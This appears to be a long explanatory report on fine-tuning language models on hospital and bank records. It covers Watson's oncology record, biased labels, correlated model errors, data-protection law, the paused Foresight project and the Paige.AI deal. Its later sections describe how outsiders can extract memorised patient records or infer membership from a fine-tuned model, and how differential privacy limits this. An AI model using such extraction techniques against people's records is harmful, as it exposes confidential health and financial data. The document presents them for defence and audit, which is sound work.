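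High concordance can mislead as well. A hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists followed Watson nearly 100 per cent of the time, which shows deference rather than independent agreement. Norden conceded in his slides that the design of IBM's concordance studies made negative findings unlikely. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM or its partner Cota, report that Watson improved the choices of oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. These doctors changed about 39 per cent of their decisions after seeing its advice. But the study measured improvement by how often they picked a treatment that Watson itself had marked green or orange. One of the three specialists in the study had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose Watson's green option 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for her colleagues, though the difference could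 be due to chance.

Survival would be a better test. In one Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 for the others. However, patients too frail for the standard treatment tend to receive something else and to die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a study of colorectal cancer, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

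### When the labels carry past unfairness

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from labels that record outcomes. American health systems use software to choose which patients get extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

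The program predicted cost reasonably well, so a test against its own labels would not have exposed the problem. Readmission labels could mislead in a similar way, because a patient who falls ill again but can't get to a hospital counts as a success.

Deleting race from the records does not solve this. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or white. The best models reached an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, but others reflected how nurses wrote. Adding "loving and caring" to a description of a patient's family could change a model's prediction from Black to white. The 42 doctors who read a selection of the notes guessed correctly only 54 per cent of the time,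 so a doctor checking such a model would probably not notice that it was relying on race.

Adam and colleagues then simulated an unfair treatment decision. They took real notes from equal numbers of Black and white patients, assigned half of the patients a condition that needed treatment, and made treatment less common for Black patients with the condition. A model trained on these decisions, without being told anyone's race, reproduced about a third of the gap, so a difference of 30 percentage points in the training data became nearly 10 in its recommendations. The model only counted words, and a language model that recognised race more reliably might reproduce more of the gap.

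A hospital can't predict a model's biases just by counting words in its records. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested an older model trained on records from a Boston hospital. The audit changed the patient's race and sex in 98 sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agreed" and "refused". Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to those in the hospital's notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that the model itself creates most of the bias, though some may have come from the general text on which the base model was trained.

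Specialised training doesn't have a consistent effect on fairness either. *CLINIC* (2025) found that medical language models showed the most skewed stereotypes about national origin, and closed general models the least. But *mFARM* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning made four small open-weight models more accurate without making them less fair.

Renting a general model doesn't avoid the problem, because it works from the same notes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine general models invented cases in which the medical facts stayed the same and only the wording changed. One version said that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", and another that he was "insisting" on it. All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes expressed doubt, blame or contempt, and one such sentence was enough to affect decisions. Asking the models to rewrite the notes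 neutrally first helped only a little. Fine-tuning could make this worse if the hospital's own doctors had responded to such wording in the same way, because the model would then be trained to match their decisions.

### Sales commissions and refused loans

Financial records can contain the judgement of people who were paid to reach a particular conclusion. In 2003, ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their investment banking business had influenced their analysts' research. A model fine-tuned on such research would learn to produce optimistic assessments of the companies whose business the bank wanted.

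Investment advice has the same problem. A firm's advisers might earn a higher commission on one fund and recommend it to many clients whom a cheaper fund would suit equally well. A model trained on those recommendations would learn which clients tended to be put in the expensive fund. It could keep recommending that fund after the firm abolished the commission, with no reference to money in its output. The firm could check for this by comparing recommendations before and after a change in commission, or by asking independent advisers to relabel a sample without knowing the commission on each product. Bridgewater's labels are less exposed to this problem because its investors were choosing what to read, not recommending products to clients.

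Past lending decisions can mislead a model even when nobody had a bad motive. If loan officers turned down most applicants from one district, a model trained on their approvals will do the same. A bank can train on defaults instead, as Revolut and Nubank do, but it observes defaults only among people who received a loan, so it never finds out how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a hospital has test results only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test. Testing the model on those patients alone can give a badly wrong estimate of its performance on everyone else. A bank could collect some of the missing data by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but some of them would default, and it would have to limit the losses.

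### Many firms, few base models

Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters both started from versions of Qwen. If many financial firms build on the same few base models, they may misread a document in the same way. When one fund misunderstands a central bank's statement, it loses some money, but if fifty funds do so at once, they may all sell the same bonds and push the price down for everyone.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company or with the same underlying design. It was also greater for more accurate models, even those made by different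 companies, so choosing another supplier offers only limited protection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. These figures overstate the danger because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

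Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly with every competent judge.

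It is still uncertain whether fine-tuning makes financial firms more or less likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Training each firm's model on that firm's own decisions should make the models differ more on the tasks the labels cover. In an event unlike anything in the labels, the models would rely more on what they learned from the base model they share, and simultaneous mistakes would do the most damage in such events. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm separately and still leave society worse off. So a firm can't count on its competitors to choose different models out of self-interest.

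### Should a local model keep local habits?

Watson's record abroad is, in one respect, an argument for institutional models. A Beijing hospital that trained a model on its own decisions would get one that covered icotinib, and a Korean hospital would get one that recommended S-1. Those decisions would already reflect the local insurance system, so neither hospital would have to explain it to doctors in New York.

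Records don't show whether a local practice is reasonable or bad. In a Chinese study of cervical cancer that Wu and colleagues reviewed, patients registered in rural areas were less likely to receive a treatment that matched Watson's advice. Perhaps they preferred treatments that needed fewer trips to the city, or perhaps they couldn't afford the better ones. In either case, a model trained on that hospital's decisions would learn to recommend different treatments for rural patients, even if the original reason was a temporary shortage of money.

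A local model may also have little to offer the experts who trained it. Doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok saw little point in adding their own treatments to Watson only to have it repeat them. A Dutch firm that worked with IBM wanted a system that would challenge doctors' thinking. Non-specialists stand to gain the most, but they are also the least able to tell when the experts' habits are wrong. A local model is therefore easiest to defend where the institution can explain why its practice differs, for example because of a drug's approval or price, and can check whether that reason still applies.

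### Checks on the labels

The most direct remedy is to use outcomes wherever they exist. The cancer centre could compare a sample of its radiologists' labels with the next scan or a biopsy. But some outcomes take years to appear, and doctors order biopsies mainly when they are worried, so the sample would be skewed towards suspicious cases. Outcomes are even harder to interpret for treatment decisions, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient on another drug.

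Using several labellers would have addressed Watson's dependence on one or two doctors. If three radiologists are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 97 per cent of the time. But the vote will repeat any mistaken habit that all three learned from the same teacher. At least one labeller should therefore come from another institution, although this costs more and may mean sharing patients' records.

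A hospital can also compare the labels with published guidelines. An automatic check against drug warnings would have caught the bevacizumab recommendation. But guidelines don't cover the hardest cases. No guideline recommendation existed for 92 per cent of the cases in which a Dutch system for colorectal cancer disagreed with doctors. Rubrics are another option. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) suggests that building models around explicit criteria can reduce the bias they pick up from past human evaluations. However, a rubric leaves out tacit expertise.

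Norden's slides proposed a simpler design for Watson, with standard guidelines as the base, adaptations for each country, and notes marking where Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice differed. STAT could not establish whether IBM ever did this. A hospital that fine-tunes a model can do much the same by keeping every labeller's answer, not only the final one, and noting where the department departs from a guideline. The software could then show a doctor when the radiologists had disagreed about similar wording. This takes specialists' time, and busy doctors may ignore these notices. But when the guideline changes or a patient complains, the hospital can find out which labels to reconsider and who chose them.

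## Which patient, client and market data may be used for training?

Patients give a hospital information so that it can treat them, and clients give a bank information so that it can lend to them or advise them. Training a model is a further use of that information. Holding data doesn't entitle an institution to train on it, and permission may have to come from a law, the person concerned or the company that sold the data.

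### American rules for medical records

In the United States, the main rules for patient data are in the Privacy Rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). A hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Operations include assessing and improving the hospital's own care. Research, which the rule defines as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, normally needs either the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The board can grant a waiver if the risk to privacy is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the work without one.

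The rule does not mention language models, so a hospital has to classify each project by its purpose. If the cancer centre wants only to sort its own reports faster, it can argue that the training is part of its operations. If it wants to find out whether such models work in hospitals generally, the project looks like research. When a training run serves both purposes, it is prudent to ask the board to review it. Even for operations, the hospital must use no more information than it reasonably needs, and pretraining on every note in the archive is hard to reconcile with that limit.

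A hospital can avoid these limits by de-identifying the records, because the Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified data. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more precise than the year. It must also know of no way to identify the patient from what remains. The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical training concludes and documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

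Free-text notes make both methods difficult. A database has a column for names, but in a note a name can appear anywhere, and other details can also identify the patient, such as a daughter's illness or a car crash reported in the local paper. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a patient whose listed occupation is former president of the state university. Software that searches for names can also mistake diseases such as Parkinson's and Wilson's for people. If a million notes contain ten identifiers each, software that finds 99 per cent of them still misses 100,000. An expert can estimate the risk from a sample that people have checked by hand, which is probably the better method for a large archive.

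Under HIPAA, a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with an outside company before sending it identifiable records for training. The company may then use the records only as the agreement and HIPAA allow. But if the agreement lets the company de-identify the records for its own purposes, HIPAA does not restrict what it does with the de-identified data, so the hospital should check for that clause before signing.

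### European rules

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an institution needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't override. Health data are a "special category", and their use must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent, the provision of care, or scientific research under a law that includes safeguards.

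The GDPR also has a purpose limitation rule, under which an institution that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The regulation treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. A hospital still needs a legal basis and must meet one of the GDPR's conditions for using health data. Member states can add further conditions, so a project that is lawful in one country may need patients' consent in another.

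The GDPR still applies to records in which names have been replaced with codes while the hospital holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The ruling helps outside recipients more than a hospital training on its own files. There is a separate dispute over whether a trained model's weights are personal data.

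The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will give outside researchers and companies a common way to apply for health records. Most of these rules will take effect in March 2029. Applicants will need a permit from a national health data access body, and patients will be able to opt out. Permit holders will be allowed to train and test algorithms on the records, but uses such as advertising and deciding to exclude people from insurance will be forbidden. They will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. A company that trains a model there may therefore have to leave the weights behind, unless it can show that nobody could recover personal data from them.

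### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. HDR UK's *The legal framework governing access to health data for research* describes data protection law as one of three overlapping layers, along with the common-law duty of confidentiality and the approvals required by bodies such as NHS England, which runs the health service in England. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, has experience with these approvals because one of its centres arranged access to the data for Foresight.

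Foresight began as a hospital model. *Foresight* (2022) describes a version based on records from two London hospital trusts and a public American dataset. At one of the trusts, South London and Maudsley, patients can opt out of the research database. Service users manage its rules, and an oversight committee must approve access.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the far larger national version on de-identified records of about 57 million people, inside a closed computing system that NHS England runs. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. The model learned to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of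 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

Family doctors had supplied some of the records for Covid-19 research. In May 2025, the month the researchers publicised the model, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. NHS England paused the project on 29 May.

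The doctors objected that nobody had told them about the new use, but did not allege that anyone had leaked a record. Each GP practice is legally the controller of its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so it decides how to share them and is accountable for the decision. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have given permission for (RCGP, 2025). The committee also asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

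NHS England replied that a data sharing agreement covered the project and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that only approved researchers could work in the closed system and that staff checked all results before they left it. The project was officially limited to Covid-19 research. The privacy campaign group medConfidential has since called that limit a fig leaf, but Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) had mentioned the limit on 8 May, three weeks before the pause.

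Limiting data to Covid research restricts a general model less than an ordinary study. An ordinary study is designed to answer a specific question, such as one about Covid and heart attacks. Foresight can predict any outcome in its vocabulary, according to project slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025). NHS England's case study lists uses beyond Covid among the team's aims. A model trained under a Covid permission can therefore make predictions far beyond Covid, and only the rules on its use prevent people from using it that way.

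The approval process was harder to defend. Independent advisers examined the overall agreement several times between 2020 and 2022 but did not review individual projects, according to a health minister's answer to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025). Every project instead needed approval from the research programme's own committee. NHS England had a representative on that committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, so NHS England could have refused. But most of the other projects were studies of particular illnesses or treatments, and a generative model of the whole population deserved separate outside review.

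The researchers left out people who had refused to share their GP records, according to ZME Science, but that refusal did not cover records of hospital visits or vaccinations. Removing the record of anyone who objected later would require training the model again.

By early June NHS England had told the researchers not to start any new projects under the agreement, and it planned to send the last few projects already under review for independent advice, according to the Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). In July 2025 medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO about Foresight's approval. Most public information about the outcome comes from medConfidential, which says in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS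 England when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

Foresight was still paused in late 2026. In August the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. Before the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and run initial evaluations, but they had not asked to take any results out of the closed system. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody has submitted the project for fresh approval. A February 2026 rule change allows wider use of the Covid GP data, but only for approved studies with patients' explicit consent (NHS England, 2026). A model trained on the whole population's data could hardly meet that condition.

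Commercial benefit was a smaller issue. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power, but NHS England says that neither had access to the data or the model. In *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*, David Strain, who chairs the BMA's board of science, warns more broadly against turning the NHS into a publicly funded source of data for private platforms. Staff at Memorial Sloan Kettering had already revolted over a company's stake in the records.

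### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

In early 2018 a start-up called Paige.AI announced that it had raised $25 million and had an exclusive deal to use Memorial Sloan Kettering's archive of 25 million pathology slides, which are thin slices of tissue that pathologists examine under a microscope. The company planned to use digital images of the slides, with the pathologists' diagnoses, to build software that detects cancer. Its founders included David Klimstra, who chaired the centre's pathology department, Thomas Fuchs, who headed a research laboratory there, and a member of the centre's board. The centre also owned shares in the company.

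In September 2018, Charles Ornstein and Katie Thomas reported for ProPublica and the New York Times that many of the centre's pathologists objected. A few insiders stood to profit from the archive, which held some 60 years of the department's work. The pathologists also questioned whether a commercial company should use patients' tissue without the patients' knowledge, even with the names removed.

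The centre defended the deal by saying that it would turn the archive into tools to help patients and that the company would receive only anonymous data. The deal probably complied with HIPAA, which lets a hospital license de-identified records without anyone's permission. The pathologists complained about fairness and oversight, which HIPAA barely covers. People with a financial interest in the company held senior posts at the institution that granted the licence, and no one represented the patients.

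Klimstra said he would give up his stake. In January 2019 the centre barred its top executives from the boards of outside drug and healthcare companies and made permanent the limits on how its leaders could profit from its work. An outside review later found that senior officials had repeatedly broken the centre's rules on conflicts of interest.

The centre's argument about benefit has held up fairly well. In 2021 Paige's prostate cancer software became the first AI pathology product to receive marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2025 Tempus, a much larger health data company, bought Paige for about $81 million and gained access to almost 7 million digitised slides, which nobody who gave tissue to Memorial Sloan Kettering could have foreseen.

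### Client files, inside information and bought data

Banks owe their clients confidentiality under contracts and, in many countries, under statute or case law. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts what client data a financial firm may share with outside companies but leaves the firm freer to use that data internally. European banks need a legal basis under the GDPR to train on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training an AI model. Payment records like those Revolut and Nubank train on can be more sensitive than they look, because a payment to a clinic may reveal an illness.

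Financial firms also hold inside information, which is not public and would probably move a share price if it were. A bank that advises on takeovers and also trades shares must keep its traders from learning about the takeovers, using information barriers such as separate files, restricted system access and lists of who knows about each deal. US law requires brokers and investment advisers to have procedures against the misuse of such information. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people to disclose it outside the normal course of their work.

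Bought data carries a third kind of restriction. Exchanges, news agencies and research firms license their material for stated uses, often with one price for people who read it on a screen and another for programs that process it. Many contracts also restrict "derived data", meaning anything the customer makes from the original, and require the customer to delete the material when the subscription ends. An older contract may not mention AI, leaving it unclear whether a trained model is derived data and whether the customer must delete it too. A firm that wants to copy Bridgewater's work on news articles and research documents should settle this in writing before training.

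### One set of weights, many permissions

A document store can enforce these barriers each time somebody asks a question, by checking who is asking and retrieving only the files that person may open. A model's weights can't be restricted this way, because whatever the model learned from a deal file is spread across them, and the model uses the same weights for every user.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its takeover files and gives the whole firm access to it. A trader asks which chemical companies are likely takeover targets, and the model ranks one of the bank's secret clients first. Instructing the model not to discuss deals doesn't reliably prevent this, because the deal files can still influence its ranking even if it follows the instruction. A filter that blocks the names of secret clients would also reveal them, because traders could see which companies were missing.

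The safe rule is that everyone who may use the model must be allowed to see every record in its training data. If Pᵢ is the set of people who may see record i, and U is the set of people who may use the model, then

U ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The right-hand side is the group of people who belong to all n sets, and it shrinks quickly as the bank adds files. If the bank advises two rival bidders through separate teams and trains one model on both teams' files, the group may be empty, in which case nobody should use the model.

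The usual remedy is a separate model for each group, or one base model with a separate LoRA adapter (the small set of added weights) for each. The software loads the adapter that matches the user's login. Adapters take up little storage. At the rank of 16 in the earlier example, an adapter has about 0.4 per cent as many weights as the matrix it adapts, so twenty groups would add about 8 per cent. But each adapter is trained on fewer examples, and one shared by a whole department could reveal a deal that only six people know about. It is simpler to keep live deals in a document store and train only on old ones. The bank still owes the clients in those old deals confidentiality after the information has stopped being market-sensitive.

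Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. A radiologist may open a patient's record to treat that patient but not out of curiosity, and psychiatric notes often have tighter limits than the rest of the record. Users have little chance of getting round these limits with a model that only outputs "progression" or "no progression", but much more with one that answers open questions.

### Training in-house or on a supplier's service

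An institution that trains an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its records on site. However, it needs suitable hardware and people who can secure it, and a small hospital may protect its servers less well than a large cloud company would. More small models are becoming available. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab and two other companies released models in November 2026 that firms can run on local hardware.

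| | Own computers | Service for open-weight models | Service for closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training records go | Nowhere | To the supplier | To the supplier |
| Who holds the new weights | The institution | The supplier, and often the institution too | The supplier |
| If the supplier closes the service | Nothing changes | The institution can use its copy elsewhere | The institution loses the model |

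Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker can download the weights they have trained. OpenAI sells fine-tuning of its closed models. In their standard business terms, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all promise not to train their general models on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. Microsoft's Azure terms also reserve a fine-tuned model for the customer that trained it.

These promises address the most obvious fear, but the institution should also find out how long the supplier keeps uploaded files, in which country, and whether its staff may read them when checking for misuse. A hospital needs to confirm that its business associate agreement covers the fine-tuning service as well as ordinary use of the model. A supplier's terms cannot give an institution a permission it lacks, so a bank whose client or data vendor has forbidden training still cannot lawfully train on that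 data.

### Governance

An institution should begin by recording where each batch of training data came from, what permission covers it, and which models it went into. Without this record, it can't tell which models to retrain when a hospital's patients withdraw, or which are affected when a bank's data licence is cancelled. Publishing part of the record helps too. HDR UK Gateway's *CCU078* is a public entry for Foresight that names the applicants and summarises the project in plain language, though the GPs' representatives did not know about the project.

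The institution also needs an approving body that includes people from outside the project and can refuse applications. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, which has ethics and lay members, only advises, but its minutes show that such scrutiny can catch problems. At its June 2025 meeting, it declined to support at least two applications as they stood. One project was described as research in the hospital trust's application but as "service evaluation" in NHS England's assessment form, and the classification affected whether it needed ethical review. In a bank, the compliance department can do this job if it sees the list of training files before training starts.

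Patients on such a body can object to uses that the law allows, as the pathologists did over Paige. Their presence can also become a formality, and the Advisory Group for Data (2026) suggested that applicants explain what changed as a result of consulting the public. Banks rarely include clients on such bodies, but they could at least tell corporate clients, in the contract, whether their files may be used to train a model, and let them refuse.

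Rules for reuse should cover a model's weights as well as the records used to train it. A model trained for one purpose should need new approval before it is used for another, and the strictest permission on any of its training data should govern the whole model. When an outside company holds a licence to the records or the model, the contract should settle what happens to them if the company is sold.

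## Can the trained model reveal the records it learned from?

A hospital with permission to train on a patient's record must still keep that record confidential, but the trained model can reveal parts of it. A model can memorise particular training records, which means it stores them in its weights, and someone can sometimes recover them. Memorisation happens even when training goes well, because storing a record's words is sometimes the only way the model can predict them.

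### Why some records are easier to memorise

Language models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common text, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. A model learns the sentence "No pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lungs, from thousands of chest scan reports, so extracting it reveals nothing about a particular patient. But if a single report describes a trombonist with a rare fungal infection, no other report helps the model predict those words, and it can reduce its error on them only by storing something specific to that report. Rare details are also the easiest for a neighbour to match to a person.

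Repetition can have a similar effect, because each appearance of a passage moves the weights in the same direction. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, and every training pass repeats the whole collection. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) point out that fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets than pretraining and often passes over them several times, so it leaves a much stronger trace of each example.

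A hospital can't prevent memorisation just by stopping training once the model is accurate. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Llama to diagnose diseases from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. They tracked one version after each pass through the training data. Its memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while its accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

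Repetition matters less when the repeated text doesn't help the model with its task. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a small Llama model on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The number of times a name appeared in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

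### Three kinds of leak

- **Reproduced text.** Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, fine-tuned the older model GPT-2 on radiology reports and gave it part of one report. It completed the report with the patient's actual measurement, 24 × 17 mm.
- **Membership.** Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model only on its own patients. An employer who has a copy of someone's referral letter, and can show that the letter was in the training data, learns that this person attended the clinic.
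- **A hidden attribute.** A model asked to write a note about a named patient might list drugs for HIV. That gives away the diagnosis even if no sentence matches the real record.

### What an outsider would need to know

The risk depends heavily on what the person questioning the model already knows. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, after continued pretraining on 378,035 notes from 192 American family practices, with patients' names left in. They had the model write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information, and checked whether it revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. They scored this by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

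| What the outsider knows | Average AUROC | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus the opening of the latest note | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The model revealed almost nothing when given facts that a casual acquaintance might know. But when it was given details that a relative could find on an appointment reminder, 96 per cent of the notes it generated contained at least one run of 30 or more tokens from the patient's real records. Ronaghi and colleagues found that the average AUROC was 0.22 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing came from training.

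These figures are close to a worst case. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, made three passes over the data, and didn't train the model further as a chat assistant. The AUROCs cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which were about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. About 36 per cent of the copied tokens were standard wording that reveals nothing.

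The model was given patients' appointment details. When it attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98 per cent of the time. But half of the test patients had an abortion on record, compared with 8 per cent of patients in the training data. At the same error rates, the model would be right about 80 per cent of the time across the training data, which is still a serious breach.

Li and colleagues assumed that the outsider already had the beginning of the record. Given the first 500 tokens, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the rest in 28 per cent of cases, up from 7 per cent before fine-tuning. Given only the first 50, it did so in 2 per cent of cases, up from none. Across 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, of which more than two-thirds were dates or ages and 901 were names.

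The Munich model leaked far less. Szep and colleagues gave it the text just before a name and the name's first letter. It completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but produced only 15 different names in each case. A larger Llama model completed fewer names after fine-tuning than before. Language models can guess common names without having seen the record, so testing only the fine-tuned model will exaggerate the leak.

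### How well can an outsider detect membership?

Ilić and colleagues describe a test for whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. It requires the record's text, the base model, and the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each token. They applied it to Llama 2 models fine-tuned on short news passages. After full fine-tuning, the test flagged 99.0 per cent of the training passages as training data, but after LoRA it flagged only 17.6 per cent. It also flagged 1 per cent of passages that were not in the training data.

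Even with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, many of the test's flags will be wrong if few of the records tested were in the training data. Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 records, and 100 of them were in the training data. The test would wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. After full fine-tuning, it would also flag 99 of the 100 training records, so half of its flags would be right. After LoRA, it would flag about 18 of the training records, and only about 15 per cent of its flags would be right.

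Detection rates for medical records vary with the dataset. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler test on a small Llama model fine-tuned on two medical datasets. At the same false-alarm rate, the test detected 4.2 per cent of the training examples from one and 26.6 per cent from the other. LoRA seems a sensible default for both privacy and cost, but it does not guarantee privacy.

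### The thin evidence from finance

No bank seems to have published such a test on its own client files. The nearest substitute is another experiment by Szep and colleagues, who trained a model to classify about 30,000 invented financial documents in seven languages. Names appeared only in the documents, not in the answers the model was trained to give, yet it could complete some of the names. Its success rate was typically 2 to 4 percentage points higher in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish. Because the documents were invented, these results are a poor guide to how much a model trained on a bank's real files would reveal.

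Models trained on payments may also need different tests. A credit model that outputs only a risk score can't reproduce a bank statement, but its scores might still reveal whether a customer was in the training data. For a model like Revolut's, which fills in hidden parts of customers' histories, an auditor should check whether it is more accurate for customers in the training data than for similar customers outside it.

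### Removing identifiers and copied text

Ronaghi and colleagues' model could link a patient to a medical history because its training records contained the patient's name beside that history. A hospital that removes names and dates of birth before training breaks most of that link, probably with little loss of accuracy, because a name rarely helps with a diagnosis. But when Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs, they found 30 identifiers that the de-identification software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use, that it was not designed to catch.

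Removing the standard identifiers may not be enough, even if the software finds them all. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that a rare combination of medicines or the timing of readings from a glucose monitor could still identify someone.

Before training, a hospital can also delete text copied between a patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5 per cent of the memorised passages that revealed something about one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deleting the copies also makes training cheaper, but it may remove evidence that a problem persisted from one visit to the next.

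### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method has this property if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training method, which includes deliberate randomness, and P is a probability. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε (ε is epsilon), plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

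Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain record was in the training data. The table shows the most the trained model could raise that estimate if δ is ignored.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible estimate after seeing the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 403 | 80 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6 |

To limit what the model can reveal about any one record, the training program works out how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides much of the effect it still has.

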